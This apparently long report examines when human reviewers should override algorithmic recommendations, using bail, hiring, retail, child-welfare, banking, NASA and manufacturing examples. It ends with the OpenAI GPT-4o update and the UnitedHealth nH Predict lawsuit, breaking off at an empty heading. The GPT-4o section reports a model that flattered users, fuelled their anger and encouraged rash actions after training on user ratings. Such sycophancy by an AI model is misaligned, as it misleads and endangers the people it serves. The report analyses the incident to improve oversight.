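Some of the weaker judges' mistakes are easy to recognise. They were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it. They overreacted after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, cutting their release rate by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges barely changed theirs.

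In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race. They were also more likely to attach conditions such as drug treatment to a release. If the treatment worked, some of their advantage came from changing defendants' behavior rather than predicting it better.

At the bank, the departing customer's letter is the kind of information the stronger judges used well. A reviewer who turns down a restaurant because another restaurant defaulted last week is acting as the weaker judges did.

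### Hiring, stock and packing

The unseen-outcome problem affects hiring too, because a firm rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that filled simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but the firms' 445 hiring managers were still free to choose whom to hire. Half of the workers left within about three months, so the firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

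Managers who often hired a lower-rated applicant when a higher-rated one was available had hires who left sooner. When a manager's rate of such exceptions was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed about 6% less time than those of other managers at the same location with similar applicants. The exceptions did not bring in more productive workers either, at least among the quarter of hires whose output the researchers could measure.

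One innocent explanation is that the green applicants had turned the job down. The data do not include offers, so Hoffman and colleagues could not rule this out completely. They could partly check it, though, because some applicants who lost out one month were hired in a later month, and the data show how long they stayed. Green applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed 12% longer. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be chance.

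These managers usually didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that a manager's judgement may be more useful when the job is complex.

Retailers can get around the unseen-outcome problem by letting staff override the software for some products and not for others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* reports such a trial at a seller of car parts, where merchants' overrides of a decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones.

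A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants changed the sales forecast, which the software then used to work out how much to stock. Profitability was 4.92% higher than when the software ran alone. This may be because the merchants supplied what they knew and left the calculation to the software, though the two trials may also have differed in other ways. The bank's reviewer could similarly cut the firm's expected revenue by 60% and run the model again instead of refusing the loan outright.

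The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele shows why knowing something extra is not enough by itself. Call the forecast's error *ε* and the person's change to the forecast *η*. After the change, the error is *ε* + *η*, and its variance (how widely the errors scatter) is:

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

People never make exactly the right change, so their changes add variance, var(*η*). The changes help only if they go in the opposite direction to the model's errors consistently enough to outweigh this added variance, which requires cov(*ε*, *η*) to be below −½ var(*η*). In the experiment, the changes added 2,361 units of variance and removed about 4,130, so they made the forecasts more accurate.

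Large changes to a model's estimate require more knowledge than small ones. If a person's changes are typically half the size of the model's errors, they improve the estimates if their correlation with those errors is more negative than −0.25. If the changes are as large as the errors, the correlation has to be more negative than −0.5. A reviewer with a vague worry about a firm may therefore improve the estimate with a small change but make it worse with a large one.

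Some people override a recommendation without having any extra information. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* studied Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm tells packers which box to use. Packers ignored it for 5.8% of packages, which slowed the work overall. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and a better solution, but sometimes they just found the instructions too complicated. The researchers revised the algorithm to allow for these habits and tested it on randomly chosen orders. Among the packages it targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time instead of 29.5%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. When staff repeatedly override the same kind of output, it may be better to fix the model than to argue over each case.

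At the fashion chain Zara, managers often set their own clearance prices instead of using the software's. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* attributes this kind of resistance to a lack of trust, which leads people to stick with what they did before. According to UCLA Anderson Review, small changes to the information on the managers' screens led them to follow the software more often.

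### When the model itself has broken down

The software in these studies was working as designed, and people may be more useful when it isn't. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gives them a risk score to help, but for a time a fault made it show wrong scores for some calls. Staff departed from the recommendation more often when the score was wrong than when it was right, even when this required a supervisor's approval.

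This is the best evidence here in favour of human review. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, by contrast, most physicians missed a far worse failure. The hotline staff probably had an advantage because they also heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, so a wrong score could contradict what they had just heard. The physicians had only a recording that was hard to judge.

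The hotline study shows that staff resisted bad scores, but it doesn't show that children ended up safer. Its findings are compatible with the bail results because someone who predicts less well than a working model can still notice when the model produces nonsense.

### Older models and language models

Most of these results concern models much simpler than those many organisations use today. The bail algorithm adds up points for things like past convictions, and the hiring test scores a questionnaire. Courts still mostly use such tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found only one court or parole system that used modern machine learning to assess crime risk, Pennsylvania's parole board. So the bail study probably still describes courts fairly well, but it is a weaker guide to a bank with a newer model.

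Overrides would probably look worse against a better model. Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs as the court's algorithm. Its misconduct rate was 0.4 points lower on average, and 95% of judges did worse than this model, compared with 90% who did worse than the court's algorithm.

Language models also change the comparison, because they can read documents. If the bank gives a language model the departing customer's letter along with the accounts, the reviewer's only remaining advantage may be what they learn by phoning or visiting the firm.

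But language models also make mistakes that don't involve prediction. For example, the output might show the customer ending one contract when the customer's letter ends all four. The reviewer can settle that by reading the letter, and the poor record of bail judges is no reason to doubt the correction.

Few field studies have followed what happens after people override a language model. The MIT Solve experiment described earlier comes close, but it did not follow how the ventures turned out. Most of the evidence for or against trusting such overrides still comes from studies of older tools.

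### Tests for trusting an override

If the reviewer says the output gets a fact wrong, someone should check the fact. That takes a few minutes and usually settles the disagreement. It is harder to decide when everyone agrees on the facts but the reviewer's prediction differs from the model's.

In those cases, the most useful question is what the reviewer knows that the model did not use. The reviewer should be able to name it, and it should matter in other cases too. The departing customer easily qualifies, because losing 60% of revenue would threaten almost any firm, but a missing telephone number would not qualify.

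The credit manager can also ask whether the reviewer would still object without the extra information. If so, the reviewer is claiming to weigh the same data better than the model. The bail study gives little support for that claim, since even the stronger judges did no better than the algorithm when they relied on information it already had.

A reviewer also deserves more trust when the model has seen few similar cases. In the spare-parts experiment, merchants' changes cut the squared forecast error for growing products by more than half, from 5.98 to 2.35, but hardly changed the error for established products. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises research at a large retailer, says that managers can improve forecasts when there is little past data or a lot of uncertainty, but can make forecasts worse when they are under pressure from people with a stake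 in the result. At the bank, that pressure might come from a branch manager who needs one more loan to meet a target.

However, any case can look unusual to someone who has read the file closely, so it is better to count similar cases in the data. If the bank's data include 400 loans to young software firms, another one is not new to the model, even if this reviewer has never handled one. If there are only six, or if all 400 date from before a sharp rise in interest rates, the reviewer has a much better argument. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* notes that predictive models are typically slow to reflect changing conditions.

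The reviewer's own record is the other thing to check. In the bail study, judges' early performance was a guide to their later performance. A judge whose early cases suggested a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in later cases. The researchers could infer little about performance from experience and qualifications, so an organisation should not use seniority as a substitute for results.

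A reliable record takes a long time to build. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, and the estimates were still too imprecise to rate most of them with confidence. Suppose a loan reviewer overrides 40 recommendations to refuse in a year, and the bank lends to all 40 firms. If each firm has a 3% risk of default, about one will default. At 9%, three or four will, a difference small enough that one unlucky year could make a good reviewer look bad.

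When the reviewer overrides a recommendation to lend, the bank can't learn whether the firm would have repaid unless it lends anyway. It could pick a few of these firms at random, offer them much smaller loans and see who repays. It could also assign applications to reviewers at random and repeat the bail comparison once it had enough cases. Angelova and colleagues suggest that their method could work in lending, among other fields.

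Until such results come in, the bank should generally follow a working model in familiar cases where the reviewer can't point to any new information. In the $80,000 case the reviewer has new information, so the 3% estimate is out of date regardless of the reviewer's record. The credit manager should get a new estimate rather than lend based on the old one.

### Whether to ration overrides

If most overrides make decisions worse, an organisation could allow fewer of them. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 business forecasters and in-depth studies of four companies, concluded that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they followed basic principles such as limiting changes to the statistical forecast.

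The spare-parts experiment shows the benefit of choosing where people intervene. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the previous year's profit. The top fifth accounted for 97% of the benefit from letting merchants change the forecasts, while changes in three of the lower tenths of the ranking lost money. If the merchants had worked only on the top 30% of products, the company would have gained about 7% more than it did by letting them work on everything, and the merchants would have saved most of their time.

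*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how someone should use a fixed number of overrides. Its motivating example is caseworkers who assign homeless households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. The rule is to override only if the gain is larger than the value of saving the override for later. For example, a caseworker might have two cases and one override left. If half of all cases offer no gain and the other half offer $8,000 on average, an override saved for the last case is worth $4,000, so the caseworker should use it now only for a gain of more than $4,000.

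The best time to use overrides depends on how much the gains vary between cases. People should save their overrides if a few cases offer very large gains, but may as well use them early if the gains are all fairly similar. In data from St. Louis, caseworkers overrode more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, but Pokharel and colleagues point out that staffing and intake schedules could also explain this.

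The model assumes that the caseworker judges the gain correctly and that an override never does harm, but the bail and hiring studies call both assumptions into question. The model helps allocate a limited number of good overrides, such as places in housing, but offers no way to prevent bad ones.

A fixed quota would suit the bank badly, because a reviewer who had used up this month's overrides by the 20th might find the customer's letter on the 21st. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that limiting discretion can demoralise managers and would hold back those who do know something valuable. If the bank wants fewer overrides, it would do better to restrict them by type of case and by the reason given. For example, a reviewer could stop a loan by pointing to a specific document, but would need a second reader for an override based on a bad feeling about the firm. Reviewers should still be free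 to object to anything, because a sudden rise in objections may be the first sign that the model has broken down.

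## Choosing who decides and on what terms the work continues

The credit manager now has a reviewer's objection, a letter the model never used and an outdated estimate. The bank has options besides refusing the loan or making it as recommended. Manufacturers face a similar choice when an item fails inspection. Under ISO 9001, the international quality management standard, they can correct the item, hold it back, tell the customer, or get authorisation to accept it as it is, according to ISO 9001 Checklist's *8.7 Control of Nonconforming Outputs*. When a reviewer rejects an AI output, the organisation can also ask for a second opinion or stop using the model for similar cases.

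### The options after a rejection

| Option | At the bank | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the reviewer's decision | Decline the loan | The reviewer has new information that others can check, and caution costs little | The bank may lose a sound borrower and never find out |
| Correct the output | Enter the lower revenue and run the model again | An input is wrong or missing | Any other fault in the model remains |
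| Get a second independent review | Another reviewer reads the file from scratch | People agree on the facts but not on what they mean | It takes time, and both reviewers may make the same mistake |
| Use the output with conditions | Lend $40,000 now and decide about the rest after 90 days | Time will settle the doubt, and the bank can limit the harm until then | Somebody has to keep track of the conditions |
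| Hold the work | Wait until someone has phoned the firm | A quick inquiry could change the decision | The applicant has to wait |
| Stop using the model for this kind of case | Send every firm with one dominant customer to an analyst | Several rejections have the same cause | People may do worse than the model did |

The bank can combine these options. It might hold the loan for two days, phone the firm, rerun the model with new figures and then lend a smaller amount.

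Correcting the output is usually the first thing to try, because it is quick and may end the disagreement. But the analyst has to correct everything the new information affects. The firm's rent and wages won't fall by 60% just because its revenue did, so it may now be making a loss even if it made a profit last year. If the analyst lowers the revenue figure but leaves last year's profit unchanged, the model will still understate the risk.

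A second review helps only if the reviewer works independently. Someone who has seen both the 3% and the first reviewer's "decline" may stay close to one of them, as the Greek teachers did with the provisional mark. The manager should also agree in advance to consider the second review whichever way it comes out. Otherwise the manager can keep asking colleagues until one approves the loan.

One rejection seldom justifies dropping the model. But if reviewers reject three recommendations in a month because a dominant customer is leaving, the model doesn't properly account for that risk. The bank could have an analyst assess any firm that gets more than half its revenue from one customer until the model's developers have fixed the problem. It should define the group narrowly, since the bail and hiring studies suggest that people often do worse than a working model on ordinary cases.

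### Weighing harm, reversibility and delay

The choice depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and how much harm a delay would do. An error in an internal draft takes a minute to fix, while the wrong dose of a drug may do permanent damage. Lending falls in between. A bank can lend more later but may never recover money it has paid out, so if it is unsure, it should start with the smaller amount. Refusing a loan isn't fully reversible either, because the firm applying may borrow elsewhere or run out of cash.

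A rough calculation can show whether it is worth waiting for more information. Suppose the bank earns $6,000 in interest if the firm repays and, to keep things simple, loses the whole $80,000 if it defaults. With a default risk of *p*, the expected value of the loan is:

6,000 × (1 − *p*) − 80,000 × *p*

This is zero when *p* is about 7%. At the model's 3%, the bank can expect to gain $3,420, but at 8% it can expect to lose $880.

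The bank therefore only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 7%. If a quick recalculation puts the risk between 5% and 12%, a phone call to the firm could change the decision and is probably worth a two-day delay. If even the most optimistic estimate is 15%, no likely answer from the firm would make the loan worthwhile on these terms, and the bank can decline it today.

This calculation leaves out the applicant, who may be unable to pay wages on Friday without the money. An organisation that counts only its own costs will hold too many cases, because it ignores the harm that delay does to applicants.

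### Who should decide

Reviewers should settle small, reversible matters on their own. If they had to send every corrected date to a manager, they would use up the time the AI saves and probably stop raising small objections. At the bank, a reviewer might be free to rewrite a draft letter, ask for another document or reduce a loan under $10,000.

Larger cases need a decision owner who has no stake in the deadline. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, describes "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts need enough expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

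The agencies had in mind people who examine a model throughout its life, but the same qualities suit someone ruling on a single loan. The reviewer has the expertise and probably the independence, but can't enforce a decision if the manager disagrees. The credit manager has the expertise and the standing, but if the manager's bonus depends on this quarter's lending, the bank should give the decision to someone else, such as the head of credit risk. The person who chose or built the model isn't a good alternative, because accepting the objection would mean admitting the model has a fault.

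NASA adopted a similar arrangement for its spacecraft. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Graham Warwick in FlightGlobal. Today NASA has "Technical Authorities" for engineering, safety and health, whose funding doesn't come from the projects they oversee. Managers at their home centre, not the project, sign their performance appraisals.

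A drawback of independence is that someone with no stake in the deadline may have little reason to care about delay. Refusing a loan also seldom brings blame, as explained earlier. The bank could make the decision owner answer for how many cases are on hold and for how long, as well as for loans that default.

A small organisation may have nobody who is both qualified and independent, but a manager from another branch is often good enough. The organisation should settle beforehand what happens if the decision owner is away. Most loan decisions can wait, but when waiting is dangerous, the reviewer should be able to take the safer course and report it afterwards.

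### Using a model while doubts remain

Banks generally validate a model, meaning they check that it works as intended, before they first use it. The US guidance also covers cases where an urgent business need doesn't allow a bank to finish validation first. In those cases, the agencies advise banks to pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them and choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

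A rejected output is a smaller matter than an unvalidated model, but the advice fits both because in each case somebody wants to rely on a model before a serious question about it has been answered. At the bank, the people who need to know about the customer's letter include whoever approves the payment and whoever will manage the account. The consultancy CRA goes further in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), recommending that banks only rarely use a model with such a question unresolved, and that they set a deadline for fixing the problem when they do. The deadline is useful because "closer monitoring" can otherwise go on for years without anyone fixing anything.

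The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and agentic AI, which they call novel and rapidly evolving, and left banks to work out suitable controls for these. The guidance would therefore cover a statistical model that produced the 3% estimate, but not a language model that read the file and wrote the recommendation. According to CRA, the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use generative and agentic AI.

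The Prudential Regulation Authority (2022), which supervises banks in the UK, was more specific in its consultation draft. It proposed that exceptions for model use should be temporary and have senior management's support. It also wanted banks to set a limit on how far a model's performance could stray from expectations, with extra controls once the model passed it. The final policy, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), made the principle on escalation less prescriptive.

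### NASA's formal dissent process

NASA has a written procedure for people who think a decision is seriously wrong. In its governance handbook, NASA (2023) gives members of a team three choices: they can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. A formal dissent needs a clear and sound rationale, and it must concern something important enough for higher management to review. It then goes through these steps:

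1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to go on record and through the formal process.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. If the matter is urgent, they can present it orally and write it up afterwards.
3. They take it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
4. Management records its decision and gives it to the dissenter. A manager who overrules the objection has to explain why.
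5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the head of NASA.

Work can sometimes continue while a disagreement is unresolved. When a NASA project manager and a Technical Authority disagree, they should resolve the matter first if possible, but the manager may "proceed at risk" if that seems best for the project. The manager must then inform the next level up on both the project and technical sides. NASA extended the directive containing these rules to January 2026 while it prepared a replacement, so some details may have changed.

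The joint statement of facts is probably the most useful part for an office that uses AI. If the reviewer and the credit manager had to write one, they would soon learn whether they disagree about the letter (is the customer ending one contract or all four?) or about the firm's chances of finding new customers. The middle choice is also useful because it lets a reviewer record a doubt without starting a dispute, so a manager can reserve escalation for the objections that need it.

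A good procedure also shouldn't demand proof that only further investigation could provide. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers cancelled a request for images of the damaged shuttle without consulting the engineers who wanted them, who then believed they had to prove a "mandatory" need for the images. Similarly, a loan reviewer shouldn't have to prove that the firm will fail to get someone to phone it.

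Other parts of the process fit AI outputs less well. NASA designed it for rare, serious disagreements. Its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, which describe an earlier version, call a dissent "a big deal". A bank that handles hundreds of applications a month can't send every rejection up two levels. It could do so for loans above a certain size and let one decision owner settle the others.

The AI system also can't be the other side in the dispute. It may generate more text supporting its recommendation, but the MIT Solve experiment showed that such text can persuade people without improving their decisions. Anyone who wants to use the output should therefore have to argue for it and sign the argument.

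Consent is even harder to carry over. When a decision puts people's safety at risk, NASA requires those people or their representatives to formally consent, and the responsible manager to formally accept the risk. Astronauts know what they are agreeing to, but a patient or a benefit claimant may not know that an AI system was involved, let alone that a reviewer objected to its output. The decision owner can't consent for them, which is a reason to accept less risk when outsiders would bear the harm.

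### Accepting a faulty item under a concession

Manufacturers can also go ahead despite a known problem under a concession, which is permission to use or release a product or service that doesn't meet its requirements. According to the ISO 9000 definition reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Concession*, a concession generally covers a limited quantity or period and a specific use. A factory might get permission to deliver 200 brackets with holes slightly too wide, for use in one type of vehicle, while it repairs the drill.

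The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 940 MOD Policy for Quality* (2021) describes how this works for British military equipment. The supplier first classifies the fault as major or minor, and must apply to the ministry only if it is major. The person who signs for the ministry must be qualified to judge the application and have formal authority to approve it. The ministry weighs the benefit of accepting the item in time, cost and performance, and considers how the fault might combine with others it has already accepted. The supplier must find and correct the cause, and the ministry reviews open concessions at suitable intervals.

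On the Ministry of Defence's *Concession Application Form*, suppliers state whether the fault will affect things such as safety, strength and reliability. They can answer "yes", "no" or "not known", but must explain any "not known". They also list similar concessions they have had.

All of this would help the credit manager. Writing "Will the firm find a replacement customer? Not known, because nobody has asked" is more useful than writing vaguely that the bank has considered the risk, and it makes clear that the next step is to ask. A list of earlier exceptions would show whether the manager keeps making the same one. The bank would also have to deal with the cause, which here is that the model has no information about customers who are leaving.

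In its guidance, the ministry also warns about suppliers who classify their own faults. A supplier may not be competent to assess a fault's effects, or may not know that its part would cause a problem elsewhere in a larger system. An organisation that buys an AI product faces the same risk if it lets the vendor decide which errors are serious.

The comparison with manufacturing has limits. An inspector can measure a hole against the drawing and show how far off the bracket is, but nobody can measure whether 3% was right for one firm, so the reviewer may have been wrong to reject it. A factory can also often trace a fault to one batch and count the parts affected. A language model that misreads one letter may misread others without anyone noticing, so a concession for "this error" may cover much less than the whole fault.

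### What makes a condition usable

"Approve, but keep an eye on it" is not much of a condition, because nobody knows who should watch what, or for how long. A usable condition has five parts, which the bank could fill in as follows:

- The limit caps the harm if the output is wrong. The bank lends $40,000 instead of $80,000 and keeps the other $40,000 back.
- The check provides new evidence about the doubt. The firm reports its revenue every month, and the bank compares it with the same month last year.
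- The owner is a named person who carries out the check and can act on the result. A credit analyst does this, with a named deputy.
- The expiry date is when the permission ends unless someone renews it. The bank reviews the loan 90 days after the first payment and makes no second payment without a new decision.
- The reversing event is a result that changes the decision immediately. If revenue in any month is more than 30% below last year's, or a report is more than ten days late, the bank cancels the second payment.

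The bank also has to decide beforehand what "reversing" means for money it has already lent. If it wants the right to demand early repayment or more security, it must put that in the loan agreement before it pays out the loan. Where nobody can undo any part of an action, as with a surgical operation, a reversing event can only stop the next one.

The check has to run long enough to detect the problem. If the customer's notice period is six months, the first three revenue reports will look as healthy as the accounts the model assessed. The bank would then release the second $40,000 shortly before the firm loses most of its revenue. So the analyst should find out when the contract ends and, if necessary, postpone the 90-day review until after that date.

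The limit and the check do different things. Suppose the new estimate of the default risk is 8%. Lending $40,000 instead of $80,000, for half the interest, halves the expected loss from $880 to $440, but doesn't turn it into a gain. (The smaller loan could even raise the risk if the firm needs the full amount to buy a machine and can't get the rest elsewhere.)

Any gain has to come from the check. Of every 100 firms like this one, eight would default. Suppose the monthly reports expose six of those eight before the review and raise no false alarms. The bank then makes the second payment to 94 firms, of which 92 repay and two default. Averaged over all 100 firms, the expected value of the second payment is:

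0.92 × $3,000 − 0.02 × $40,000 = $1,960

The bank can expect to gain $1,520 per firm after subtracting the $440 expected loss on the first payment. The figures are invented, and real reports would miss more failures and wrongly stop some sound firms. But the example shows that a condition can make a doubtful loan worthwhile if the check is informative and the bank acts on it.

### When nobody tracks the conditions

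If nobody reads the revenue reports and the second payment goes out on schedule, all 100 firms receive the full $80,000. The expected loss is back to $880 per firm, although every file describes a cautious loan with monthly monitoring. That may be worse than lending the full amount openly, because colleagues will assume that somebody is monitoring the loans.

When a space shuttle part didn't meet its requirements, NASA managers could grant a waiver that let the shuttle fly with it, and these waivers often stayed in force indefinitely. John Kelly's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (2005) reports that there were nearly 6,000 waivers when Columbia took off on its last flight in 2003. Of these, 1,672 concerned flaws in critical systems, twice as many as when the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated back to a clear-out after the Challenger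 accident.

After the Columbia accident, a two-year review cut the number of waivers to about 500. Many of those NASA removed were duplicates or concerned parts that had been redesigned or no longer flew, so the twelvefold reduction didn't make the shuttle safer by the same factor. These waivers had done harm mainly by hiding the ones that still mattered. A team that examined the programme after an engine malfunction in 1999 found that the number of waivers and the way NASA approved them made the accepted risks "invisible" to managers. Kelly doesn't report that a waiver caused the loss of Columbia.

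A bank can lose track of its conditions in more ordinary ways. Revenue reports may go to an analyst who has changed jobs, or a manager may extend the review date twice because the quarter is busy. Twenty conditional loans may each look reasonable even though twelve of the firms supply the same struggling retailer.

The bank should therefore keep all open conditions on one list, sorted by expiry date, and have someone other than the managers who granted them review it every month. Payment software should block the second $40,000 until the analyst has entered the revenue figures and the decision owner has approved the payment, so that the money isn't released if someone forgets the review. If the list grows faster than people can check it, the bank should stop granting new conditions and hold or decline the doubtful loans.

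## Two cases in which work went ahead over reviewers' doubts

The bank and its $80,000 loan are invented, but OpenAI faced a choice like the credit manager's in April 2025. Some of its testers had doubts about a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, though the figures looked good. OpenAI went ahead and has since admitted that this was a mistake. The US health insurer UnitedHealth is fighting a lawsuit over whether it pressed staff to keep to an AI tool's predictions about how long patients needed care. It denies most of the allegations, so much less about that case is settled.

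### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The main source is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week after the launch. The model, GPT-4o, ran in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Before an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, tested for safety, and tried the new version on a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks", looking for problems the other checks might miss.

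Some of these testers said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), although staff had been discussing that risk for a while, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI doesn't report that any tester asked it to stop the launch, so this was a doubt rather than a rejection.

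The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were reason enough to hold back the update. It launched because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began putting the old version back, which took about 24 hours.

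The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It then judged the new version partly by the same kind of ratings. People often like being agreed with, so a flattering model would probably do well in such a trial.

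Suppose the team had put the chance that the testers had noticed something serious at 20%. Suppose also that a sound update would please users in 80% of trials and a sycophantic one in 90%. After a good trial, the chance of a serious problem is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

These figures are invented, but a result that is about equally likely whether or not the testers are right is weak evidence on that question. The team needed a test that a sycophantic model would fail.

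### What a written objection and a reversing event would have changed

OpenAI could have asked the testers to write down which answers felt off and in what way. A few examples might have revealed the flattery. They might also have led to a note about an overly warm tone, which a busy launch team could have dismissed as a matter of taste.

Attaching a condition to the release would probably have helped more. OpenAI could have released the update to 1% of users first, about 5 million people a week. It could also have written a few hundred test messages in which the user is plainly mistaken or about to do something rash, and counted how often the old and new versions went along with the user. A large increase in the new version would have been the reversing event. A fall in user ratings would have been a poor choice for that event, because the model had been trained to get good ratings.

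The reversing event itself would have saved little time, because OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. Most of the benefit would have come from exposing fewer people during those three days.

OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, based on testers' impressions even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and list known limitations when it announces an update. These are sensible changes, and the first gives testers a power they lacked. But OpenAI didn't say how strong a doubt has to be to stop a launch, or who decides. It also didn't say how many testers objected or how forcefully, which makes it hard to judge how bad the original decision was.

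### UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, many older patients spend some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, where they get daily nursing or rehabilitation. In July 2019, a company called naviHealth began managing some of this care for UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020. naviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will stay by looking at similar past patients. Its database covers about six million patients, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

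Refusals rose steeply over the next few years, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, based on the insurer's own data. UnitedHealthcare initially refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, which the subcommittee describes as naviHealth's first full year of managing them. Its refusal rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

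The increase is well established, but it's unclear what caused it. The figures count requests to enter a facility, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make those decisions. But the patients named in the lawsuit lost their coverage when they were already in a facility. The subcommittee obtained an nH Predict report on one patient who entered a facility in June 2019. The tool projected a stay of 16.6 days, and the patient's lawyer says naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. The timing suggests that the projection may have influenced the refusal, but this is only one patient.

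In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that staff were under pressure to keep to the tool's projections. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT said internal documents showed that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. The Senate subcommittee repeated STAT's reporting on such goals but cited no documents of its own to confirm it.

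Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their complaint, as quoted in *UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, alleges that employees who depart from the tool's prediction "are disciplined and terminated" even when further care is justified. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. Potter writes that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for almost a year of care until Lokken died. UnitedHealth accepts that it refused coverage and that Lokken's side appealed, but denies that the tool made the decision.

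### The company's reply

When the families sued, UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit "has no merit" and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gave a much fuller reply in February 2026. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, deal with patients and facilities. They can approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient needs the care, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to that patient without relying on nH Predict.

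The company says coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs to be there. At each review, the coordinator either approves more time or refers the case to a doctor.

Even if all of this is accurate, the tool could affect who loses coverage. A coordinator under pressure to match a 17-day prediction has a reason to schedule a review for around day 17 and to refer the case instead of approving another week. The doctor may never look at the prediction, but it has influenced which cases arrive and when. If doctors refuse 30% of the cases they see, and pressure on coordinators raises referrals from 100 to 200, refusals will rise from 30 to about 60, assuming the extra cases are similar to the others.

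UnitedHealthcare had already tested a different tool in early 2021, which picked out requests for automatic approval and sent the rest to staff. Minutes of an internal committee recorded faster reviews and more refusals during the tests. They attributed the extra refusals to evidence against the requests that the original review had missed. That could be an improvement, but the Senate subcommittee doesn't settle whether it was. Even under a rule that only people may refuse care, software can change how often they do.

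### Where the lawsuit stands

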